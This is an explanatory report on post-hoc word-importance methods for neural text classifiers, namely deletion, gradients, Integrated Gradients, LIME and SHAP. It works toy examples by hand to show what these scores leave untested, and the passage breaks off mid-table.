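# Explaining neural text classifiers after training: what word-importance scores show and what they leave untested

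## What is a word-importance score, and what would make an explanation testable?

A text classifier is a computer model that takes a text and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. People use classifiers to sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag toxic comments and file accident reports under the right code. Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical settings until it reproduces the labels on a collection of examples. Nobody writes down a rule for the decision, and the user gets a label without a reason. The most common remedy is a second procedure, run after training, that assigns each word of the text a number for its importance to the decision. A screen shows these numbers as colours, with stronger colours for more important words.

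### From a text to a label

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("unfulfilling" may become two or three tokens). This report calls them words where the difference does not matter. For each token, the model has a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers learned in training. The network's layers mix the vectors of the whole text, so the vector at "bad" can depend on whether "not" precedes it. The last layer produces one number for each label, called a logit. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all labels. For example, logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give "positive" a probability of about 0.88. The classifier normally chooses the label with the highest probability.

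Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate this with invented predictions for sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film-review sentences. "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy" has a probability of 0.91 for its correct label, positive. "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" has a probability of only 0.18 for its correct label, negative, so the classifier wrongly classifies it as positive.

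A person can follow the branches of a decision tree and see what the program will do. Anyone who has a neural classifier can print every number it computes, but *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) points out that looking at these computations does not directly let anyone predict or explain the classifier's behaviour.

Madsen and colleagues call methods post-hoc if they explain a model after training. These methods do not change the model, so they cannot make it less accurate, and they also work on models that nobody designed to be explained. Critics doubt whether we should expect true explanations from such models at all. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the whole model. Word-importance scores are post-hoc, and they are local because they apply to one text and one output.

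*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) considers a model *f* that maps an input *x* with *d* features to a single number *f*(*x*), typically the logit of one label. An attribution method returns *d* numbers, one per feature, that divide the credit or blame for *f*(*x*) among the features. "Attribution" is thus another name for an importance score. For text, the features are tokens. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one score per token as the most common kind of highlight.

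*AISA* (2026) describes a safety system for highway construction whose classifier codes accident reports by event, source, nature of injury and part of body. The system uses one of the simplest methods for computing word-importance scores. It removes one word from the report, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the chosen code drops. It repeats this for every word and highlights the words with the largest drops.

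### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real classifiers have too many possible inputs to list. An invented classifier with a two-word vocabulary has only four, so a table can show its entire behaviour. It gives each review a score *s* for "positive" and labels the review positive when *s* is above 0.

| Words in the review | Score *s* | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | negative |
| "not" | −1 | negative |
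| "bad" | −3 | negative |
| "not bad" | +2 | positive |

Suppose *s* is +2 for the review "not bad". Deleting "not" leaves "bad" and lowers *s* to −3, so the deletion score for "not" is 5. Deleting "bad" leaves "not" and lowers *s* to −1, so the deletion score for "bad" is 3. A display might colour both words green, with "not" darker.

A reader who sees only the colours, without the table or the method, could reasonably conclude that "not" is a positive word for this classifier, or that "not" by itself would earn a positive label. Both are false, since "not" alone scores −1. The statement about deletion is true, but the colour doesn't show that it represents the effect of deleting the word.

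### What a highlight asserts

The same trouble arises with a real review:

> They felt like the **same** movie to me.

In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) ran this sentence through RoBERTa, a widely used neural language model they had trained further to judge film reviews. SHAP, a scoring method, gave "same" −0.82, where negative scores count towards a negative label. A highlighted display would show the word in deep red. This looks sensible because the sentence complains about sameness. What has the reader learnt about the classifier?

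Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list claims that people might read into a highlight, including that the marked text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, or that it includes all the information that informed the decision. They group these readings into evidence, where the marked words back up a decision that may rest on more than those words, and summary, where the marked words could replace the text. If "same" is sufficient, the classifier should also call the one-word review "same" negative. If "same" holds all the information that mattered, rewriting the other seven words should make no difference. If it is only evidence, neither follows. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about models that first pick out words and then classify on those words alone, but highlights from post-hoc methods are just as ambiguous.

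Explanations are also ambiguous for users. In interviews and feedback for *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants treated the explanation as an account of both the review and what the AI had considered. The vast majority judged word-highlighting negatively.

People can misread even the simple message that one word mattered more than another. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with words coloured at randomly chosen intensities, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a given word had been "to the model". Because the colours were random, the ratings could only show how people read colours. Short words got lower ratings overall, and the ratings also varied with sentence length, word position and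 several other properties unrelated to the score. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. Better graphics therefore help somewhat, but a bar labelled "importance: 0.8" still doesn't explain what importance means.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade people and be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had distinguished plausibility from faithfulness earlier in 2020, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the model. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual grounds.

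They also invent a heat map, another name for a coloured text, to show how easily a test can confuse the two properties. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, distrust those predictions, and make better decisions as a result. But because the highlights are random, they don't explain how the classifier made its predictions. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Users' approval doesn't prove it either, because anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to judge the explanation would not need it.

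*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* measures faithfulness against the model's "true reasoning process", which is hard to determine for a neural network. The model's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which texts, is a more manageable standard because an explanation can be checked against it. However, two classifiers could agree on every text but compute their outputs differently, and an explanation that is accurate about behaviour would not reveal the difference. That seems an acceptable loss for people affected by the outputs.

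An explanation is shorter than the model, so it loses information and will be inaccurate on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is to the model and stop looking for single counterexamples.

### Testable explanations

An explanation is testable if it predicts what the classifier will do on texts the tester has not yet run through it, so that running them can prove the prediction wrong.

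Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, use nearly this definition for medical images, and their case study includes a failed test. They took a model that predicts outcomes for patients with colorectal cancer from tissue slides, with a higher score for a worse outlook. According to the explanation they tested, invasion into fatty tissue raises the score and well-differentiated tissue lowers it. They moved the model's field of view across the slides to bring in one feature at a time. Fat cells among tumour cells raised the score, as the explanation implied. Normal glands also raised it, although the explanation implied that they would lower it. The researchers could show that this part of the explanation was wrong because it was specific enough to predict which way the score would move.

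Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the idea into a graded measure, of the kind that Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for. Another model guesses what the model under study will answer on a nearby case, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 large language models it came to between 11 and 37 per cent, while 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled every guesser. These were explanations that the models wrote about themselves in sentences, so the figures do not carry over to word scores. The form of the test does. So does a warning about its range: if the new case is too far from the old one, a correct guess depends on general knowledge and reveals little about the explanation.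 A testable statement has to come with the set of texts that it covers.

Schirris and colleagues would say that a heat map is a measurement, not an explanation. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, reach a similar verdict by asking which specific question each kind of explanation answers. An explanation that names a change to the input answers what would have to be different for another prediction. Word-importance scores are supposed to answer "which features are important?", but different methods give very different answers, so they can't all be formalising the same idea. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) likewise finds no formal gold-standard definition of feature-based explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue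 more broadly that current explanation methods in general do not address well-defined problems.

This is true of the word "importance" but not of every score. "Deleting 'not' lowers the score by 5" is a definite claim that anyone can test by running the toy classifier on "bad" and checking whether the score is −3. Zhou and colleagues make an equally definite claim that setting the vector for "great" to zero lowers the prediction by 32%. Readers can't test an explanation that only highlights "not" in dark green without stating the method behind it.

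A complete statement of a word's importance score includes the assumptions behind it and its unit. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions, such as what "absent" means for a word and what the method compares the prediction with, and that a score has meaning only relative to them. The unit matters because equal changes in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. In a two-label classifier that holds the other logit at 0, a fall from +2 to −3 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.05 and changes the label. A fall from +8 to +3 lowers it from nearly 1 to 0.95, with no change that a user would notice.

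A deletion score also concerns only one altered text. The method has already run the classifier on that text to obtain the score, so a user who repeats the run is just checking the original measurement. The score does not predict whether the same word will matter in another review.

### What people want explanations for

How much this narrowness matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer looking for an error needs an idea of what to test. If the scores for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" put most of the weight on "handsome", the developer can guess that this word outweighs "unfulfilling", run the classifier on "unfulfilling suspense drama", and see whether the label turns negative. Because the developer tests the guess, the scores can be rough or partly wrong, as long as the scores point to real errors often enough to be worth following up.

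Predicting the classifier's next decision requires a statement that holds beyond the text at hand. In one positive review, SHAP gave "memorable" a score of 0.48 and "for" a score of −0.02, which suggests that strongly positive words get high scores and function words get scores near zero. Zhou and colleagues tested this by predicting that words more positive than "memorable", such as "flawless" or "charming", would score at least 0.48. This held 3.1% of the time. To make it hold about 90% of the time, they had to widen the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be informative. Function words stayed within 0.05 of zero in only 64% of cases. These rules also predict only scores, and predicting the classifier's labels would take a further step.

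When someone uses an explanation to contest a decision, generality matters less because they care about one text, but the explanation must be faithful on that text and bear on the outcome. Madsen and colleagues connect this use with accountability and with the "right to explanation" that they see in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier labels it negative because of "Iran", but the explanation highlights "disappointed". The reviewer sees an understandable mistake about one word and has no reason to object to anything worse. If the explanation had been that replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" turns the label positive, the reviewer would have had grounds for a complaint, and anyone could have confirmed them by making the replacement.

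## How are word-importance scores computed?

Some methods for scoring words compare the classifier's output on the full text with its output on copies that have words missing, so they need only the outputs. Others use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as the input vectors change. Computing these requires access to the network's internals. The examples throughout use the toy classifier from the previous section, which gives an empty review a score of 0, "not" −1, "bad" −3 and "not bad" +2.

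### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion, the method in the highway safety system, gives word *i* the score

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*).

In the previous section's example, "not bad", deletion gives "not" a score of 5 and "bad" a score of 3. These word scores add up to 8, although the classifier scores the whole review only 2 higher than an empty one. Deleting either word breaks up the phrase, so both word scores include the phrase's effect.

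In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus probed image classifiers in much the same way, by covering one patch of the picture at a time. For language, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasing words, phrases, single dimensions of the word vectors and units inside the network. Erasures that improve a decision also reveal words that the model wrongly relies on.

The importance formula from that work, as *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) sets it out, takes the relative change in the logarithm of the correct label's probability and averages it over a collection of texts. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 makes the logarithm about ten times as large in magnitude, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 makes it only about a third larger. The first fall therefore counts for much more, although a plain difference would treat the two as equal.

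"Without word *i*" also needs a definition. A program can delete the word and close the gap, replace it with a special mask token, or keep its position and set its vector to zeros. The classifier may score these three inputs differently. The program may also delete tokens instead of words, so that "unfulfilling" loses only its first part. Once these details are settled, the method is deterministic. A text of *d* words takes *d* + 1 runs of the classifier.

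### Gradients

A network's inputs are vectors, so a program can also measure how the output changes when a word's vector changes very slightly. The derivative of the output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes as that number changes, and the gradient is the list of all these derivatives. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many words the text has.

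Derivatives of the toy classifier require a formula that covers words that are only partly present. Let *a* stand for the presence of "not" and *b* for the presence of "bad", each running from 0 to 1:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = −*a* − 3*b* + 6*ab*

This reproduces all four scores. For the full review, the derivative with respect to *a* is −1 + 6*b* = 5, and the derivative with respect to *b* is −3 + 6*a* = 3.

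In a real network each word has a long vector and so has a long list of derivatives, which the program must reduce to one number. One way is to take a norm, a measure of the list's overall size. Madsen and colleagues point out that a norm loses the sign, so the reader can't tell whether a word counts for or against the label. Another way, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the matching number *x*(*i*, *j*) in the word's vector and adds up the products:

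score(*i*) = Σ over *j* of *x*(*i*, *j*) × ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*, *j*)

Both toy inputs equal 1, so multiplying by them leaves the scores at 5 and 3. The argument for multiplying comes from linear models, where practitioners regularly debug a prediction by looking at each coefficient times its feature's value. By analogy, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard gradient times input as a reasonable starting point. Madsen and colleagues report the counterargument that the input values do not directly describe the model, so including them may make the explanation less faithful.

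In the toy case, gradient times input agrees with deletion only because the formula is linear in each word separately. Changing 6*ab* to 6*a*²*b* leaves all four reviews' scores the same, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the deletion scores remain 5 and 3. But the derivative for "not" rises to 11. A gradient depends on what the network outputs for inputs between real texts, which contain vectors that no word has, and running the network on reviews can't reveal those outputs.

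Gradients can also miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network with one input *x* whose output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, even though changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along a whole path. The user picks a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The program then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text:

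IG(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*)) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*) at the point *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′) d*α*

The input is the baseline at *α* = 0, the text at *α* = 1, and a mixture of the two in between. The integral is the average derivative along the path. In the flat example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. When a word is represented by a vector, the program adds up the results for the vector's dimensions.

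For the toy classifier with the baseline (0, 0), *a* and *b* both equal *α* along the path. The derivative is −1 + 6*α* for "not" and −3 + 6*α* for "bad", and these average 2 and 0. The scores are therefore 2 and 0, and they add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full review and the empty one. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for every differentiable network and every baseline.

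A program approximates the average with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking whether the scores add up as they should and adding steps if they don't. With 20 evenly spaced steps ending at the full review, the toy scores are 2.15 and 0.15, and their sum of 2.3 is noticeably too high. With 300 steps the sum is 2.02. With a single step the method is the same as gradient times input, and the scores are again 5 and 3.

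The choice of baseline affects the scores more than the number of steps does. If the path starts from the review "bad" instead of the empty review, only "not" changes, so "not" scores 5 and "bad" scores 0. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of zero vectors. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input to a text network, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero naturally represents a word with no importance. They also recommend a baseline with an output near zero. Madsen and colleagues mention a baseline made of padding tokens, which programs normally use to fill up short texts. The scores also depend on the intermediate points of the path. With the 6*a*²*b* version of the toy formula, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives "not" 3 and "bad" −1, so "bad" now appears to count against a positive label although no review's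 score has changed.

Such scores can still help find errors. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that "how many" counted toward a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted toward a yes/no answer.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a route that works for any classifier, including one that is not a neural network. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), approximates the classifier near one text by a weighted sum

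*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of words, *z*ᵢ is 1 if a copy of the text keeps word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight *w*ᵢ is that word's score.

The program first makes many damaged copies of the text. For each copy it picks at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the classifier on every copy and chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

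Σ over copies of *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

This is ordinary linear regression, except that *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues set *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the cosine distance between the copy's word counts and the original's. In a text of any length with no repeated words, a copy that keeps half the words is at a distance of about 0.29. Its weight is 0.92 if *σ* is 1 and 0.25 if *σ* is 0.25. A finished heat map usually doesn't show *σ* or the distance formula.

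Suppose the program uses each of the toy classifier's four possible reviews once. If all four have equal weight, the regression gives "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 0. If the full review has weight 1, each single-word review 1/2 and the empty review 1/4, "not" scores 3 and "bad" scores 1. Changing only the weights therefore moves "bad" from no importance to positive importance, while the classifier, the text and the four outputs stay the same.

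The regression also produces a constant *w*₀ and an error, and these can be more informative than the scores. With equal weights, *w*₀ is −1.5. The fitted sum predicts 0.5 for "not bad", where the true score is 2, and it is also off by 1.5 on each of the other three reviews. It predicts a positive label for "not" alone. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a classifier is strongly non-linear close to the text. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the damaged copies and showing the user the result.

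The original LIME limits the number of words with a score to keep explanations short. Lasso, a procedure that favours solutions with many zero weights, picks the words, and a second regression then scores them. A word can therefore be left uncoloured because Lasso picked another word instead. The original LIME also treats a text as a bag of words, a list of word counts without order, so removing a word removes every occurrence of it. Later users have masked words instead, and Madsen and colleagues describe LIME with a logistic regression, whereas the original uses a squared error. Two programs called LIME can differ in all these ways.

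Ribeiro and colleagues report that computing scores from 5,000 damaged copies takes less than three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees. A large neural network takes longer. Because the program draws the copies at random, a second run gives somewhat different scores unless it starts from the same random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

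The method has nonetheless exposed a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on texts held back from training. The highlighted words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Guided by these scores, they counted words in the training set and confirmed the problem. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

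### Shapley values and SHAP

Deletion measures what a word adds when all the other words are present. LIME combines results from many versions of the text, each with different words removed, using weights that someone has to choose. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory when he showed how to divide a joint payoff among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part.

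Applied to text, his solution starts with no words, adds them one by one in some order and records how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. "Not bad" has two. If "not" arrives first it changes the score by −1, and if it arrives second it changes it from −3 to 2, which is +5. The average is 2. "Bad" contributes −3 when it comes first and +3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. (Order here means the order in which the calculation adds the words; their positions in the sentence stay the same.)

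For *d* words the same average is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ over *S* of [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* runs over all sets of words that leave out *i*, |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms. Sarpong and Commey state them for features:

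- The scores add up to *v*(all words), where *v* counts the output for no words as zero.
- Two words with interchangeable effects get equal scores.
- A word that never changes the output gets zero.
- If one payoff is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Computing these unique scores exactly requires running the classifier on every set of words, and the number of sets doubles with each added word. The eight-word review about the "same movie" has 256 sets, so an exact calculation is easy. A 20-word review has more than a million, and a 100-word review has about 10³⁰. One alternative is to estimate the scores by sampling orders at random. Each order takes about as many runs of the classifier as there are words, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

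Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) along with several approximations. Kernel SHAP, which treats the classifier as a black box, turns the problem into the same kind of regression as LIME but uses the weight

*π*(*z*) = (*d* − 1) / [*C*(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

for a copy that keeps *k* of *d* words, where *C*(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those *k* words. For an eight-word text, each copy with seven words counts 20 times as much as each copy with four. So does each copy with just one word, whereas LIME gives such distant fragments the least weight. For the empty and the full text the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted sum to match the classifier exactly on both.

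In the toy case this fixes the constant at 0 and makes the scores add up to 2. The scores that then best fit the two single-word reviews are 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression always gives the Shapley values if it includes every subset, but sampling the subsets gives an estimate. Programs can also reduce the number of runs by treating several words as one feature. According to Madsen and colleagues, a variant called Partition SHAP is claimed to need a number of runs that is about the square of the number of features. Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP is faster for neural networks because it passes scores backwards through the layers, but it requires access to them.

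This does not yet define *v*(*S*), the classifier's output when only the words in *S* are present. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over inputs that contain those words. If the only known word is "bad", that would mean averaging over everything a reviewer might have written around it. Since that is hard, their approximations assume that features occur independently of one another or, more simply, replace the missing ones with a single typical value. Text programs often just delete or mask the missing words, and Madsen and colleagues note that SHAP relies on such texts being valid inputs to the classifier.

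The consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose that half of all reviews in the toy vocabulary are "not bad" and the other half contain neither word. There are now three reasonable meanings of "absent":

| Meaning of an absent word | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The program deletes the word | 2 | 0 |
| The program fills it in at random from the reviews, independently of the other word | 1.75 | 0.75 |
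| The program fills it in from reviews that contain the known words | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row gives exact Shapley values for the same classifier and text. In the last row, the words share the credit equally because whenever one is present, the other is too. Sarpong and Commey report an ongoing dispute over the last two meanings. Janzing and colleagues favour independent filling for nearly all purposes because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object to independent filling for risk management because it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. The first two rows seem more useful to a reader who wants to know what the classifier computes, since the third partly describes how people write reviews.

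### Relevance propagation and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, until the whole score has reached the input. The user chooses the rule for dividing the score. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but get different importance scores from this method.

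Attention weights set how much each position in the text draws on every other position. Many networks already compute them to make a prediction, so using them as importance scores takes no extra computation. But information also travels through other parts of the network, so Sundararajan and colleagues consider the weights an incomplete measure of word importance.

### Costs and hidden choices

Every method requires someone to choose which output to explain. Madsen and colleagues note that it can be the predicted label or the correct one, and these differ only when the classifier makes a mistake. The output can also be a logit or a probability. If the other label's logit is 0, the toy scores of 0, −1, −3 and 2 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.88. The Shapley values of these probabilities are 0.30 for "not" and 0.08 for "bad", so "bad" is mildly positive on the probability scale,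 though it was neutral on the logit scale.

The table lists the other choices. A run means one prediction. The toy classifier has no layers to pass relevance or attention through.

| Method | "not", "bad" | Cost for *d* words | Needs internals? | Choices the user seldom sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5, 3 | *d* + 1 runs | no | how to remove a word; words or tokens |
| Gradient times input | 5, 3 | one pass forwards, one back | yes | product or norm |
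| Integrated Gradients | 2, 0 | typically 20 to 300 passes each way | yes | baseline; path; number of steps |
| LIME | 2, 0 or 3, 1 | one run per copy, often thousands | no | removal; weights; number of copies; seed; number of words scored |
| Exact Shapley values | 2, 0 | 2ᵈ runs if absence means deletion | no | meaning of "absent" |
| Kernel SHAP | 2, 0 with all subsets | one run per sampled subset | no | meaning of "absent"; number of samples; seed; grouping of words |
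| Relevance propagation | – | one pass forwards, one back | yes | division rule for each layer |
| Attention weights | – | one pass forwards | yes | which layers to use and how to combine them |

If "absent" means an average over many replacement words, the costs in the Shapley and Kernel SHAP rows rise by the number of replacements.

### In what sense the methods are heuristic

Lundberg and Lee call LIME's weights heuristic, meaning that they were chosen because they seemed reasonable, without proof that they are the right ones. They show that with these weights the scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. Local accuracy requires the constant and the scores to add up to the classifier's actual output. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a word's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, the word's score must not fall. The toy example violates local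 accuracy because, with the unequal weights, LIME's constant and scores add up to 1.33 instead of 2.

Exact Shapley values meet both requirements, and the theorem behind them is sound, but it applies only after *v* is fixed. It determines how to divide the payoffs, but not what a review with a missing word is worth. The three rows of Shapley values came from different choices of that worth. Sampling adds an error that more runs can reduce, but more runs don't help in choosing *v*.

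Sundararajan and colleagues argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods, though none of these results determines which baseline to use.

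The axioms also don't decide between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which agree on the toy classifier but can differ elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the entire path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

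"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" turned to axioms because it found no experiment that could reliably distinguish a bad scoring method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of altering the input. This was sensible, but it limits what the method guarantees. The axioms ensure that the scores for a given text add up to the difference between the model's output for that text and its output for a baseline input, but they don't guarantee what label any other text would get.

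## What do the scores leave out even when they are computed exactly?

Two classifiers can get the same importance scores and still behave in opposite ways, even when the scores are computed exactly and all the settings are reported. The toy classifier from the previous sections will be called *f*. A second classifier, *g*, ignores "bad" and gives a review a score of 2 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Both classifiers label a review positive when its score is above 0.

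| Words in the review | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, negative | 0, negative |
| "not" | −1, negative | 2, positive |
| "bad" | −3, negative | 0, negative |
| "not bad" | 2, positive | 2, positive |

For the review "not bad", the Shapley values are 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad" under both classifiers, if the program deletes absent words. In *g*, adding "not" raises the output by 2 whether it is added first or second, and adding "bad" changes nothing. In *f*, adding "bad" changes the output by −3 in one order and +3 in the other, which average to 0.

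Deleting "bad" lowers the score from *f* to −1 and turns its label negative, while *g* still gives 2 and a positive label. A user who sees a zero next to "bad" and concludes that the word makes no difference is therefore right about *g* but wrong about *f*. Integrated Gradients with the empty review as its baseline doesn't distinguish the two either, because it also gives 2 and 0 for both.

### Where the interaction goes

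The formula for *f* is −*a* − 3*b* + 6*ab*, and the formula for *g* is 2*a*, where *a* and *b* stand for the presence of "not" and "bad". The term 6*ab* is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both words are present. Because each word gets only one number, the interaction can't be recorded separately, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each word. "Not" gets −1 + 3 = 2 and "bad" gets −3 + 3 = 0, the same scores as for *g*.

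For any two-word classifier that gives the empty review 0, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the scores of the two words alone and *I* the interaction. Then

*φ*₁ = *m*₁ + *I*/2 and *φ*₂ = *m*₂ + *I*/2.

For every classifier with *m*₁ = 2 − *I*/2 and *m*₂ = −*I*/2, the importance scores are therefore 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Setting *I* to 0 gives *g*, and setting it to 6 gives *f*. When *I* is −4, the classifier outputs 4 for "not", 2 for "bad" and 2 for "not bad". Deleting "not" from "not bad" then leaves the output unchanged, although "not" is the only word with a nonzero importance score. Deleting "bad", which has a score of 0, doubles the output.

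The scores lose more information as the text gets longer. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes a standard way to prove that Shapley values are unique. The proof splits the model's outputs for all sets of words into effects, each of which appears only when every word in a particular group is present. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the words in its group. The eight-word review about the "same movie" has 247 groups of two or more words, and its eight scores combine the effects of all of them.

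Changing the definition of "absent" changes which classifiers get the same scores, but different classifiers can still share them. If the program includes each missing word at random half the time, the Shapley values become 1.75 and 0.75 for *f* and 1 and 0 for *g*, so the scores now distinguish these two. But a classifier with no interaction between the words, which gives −3 to the empty review, 0.5 to "not", −1.5 to "bad" and 2 to "not bad", also gets 1.75 and 0.75, and has the same average output as *f*. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" leaves this classifier's label positive but turns the label from *f* negative.

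Deletion scores separate *f* (5 and 3) from *g* (2 and 0) because the method has run both classifiers on the texts in question, but they fail to separate some other pairs. A classifier that gives 2 to any review with at least one of the two words gets deletion scores of 0 and 0, because the remaining word is enough to keep the output at 2. A classifier that gives 2 to every review gets the same scores. Telling these two classifiers apart requires deleting both words.

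### A theorem about guessing

A single number loses more than interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large family of scoring methods can do no better than guessing at some basic questions about a model, and the proof does not rely on interactions.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it did for Integrated Gradients, except that the scores may add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over several baselines. The definition needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) points out that a model that always outputs the same number depends on none of its features, so all its scores should be 0, but without a baseline they would have to add up to that number.

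Under Shapley's linearity axiom, when two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two models. The proof uses this axiom for models that apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. For such a model, a feature's score under SHAP or Integrated Gradients is its function's value at the input, minus that function's value at the baseline or its average over the baselines.

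That leaves the function free to do almost anything elsewhere. Take a single numerical feature with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Here are three functions that it might pass through:

| Feature value | Steady rise | Rise, then fall | Rise, then flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (actual input) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

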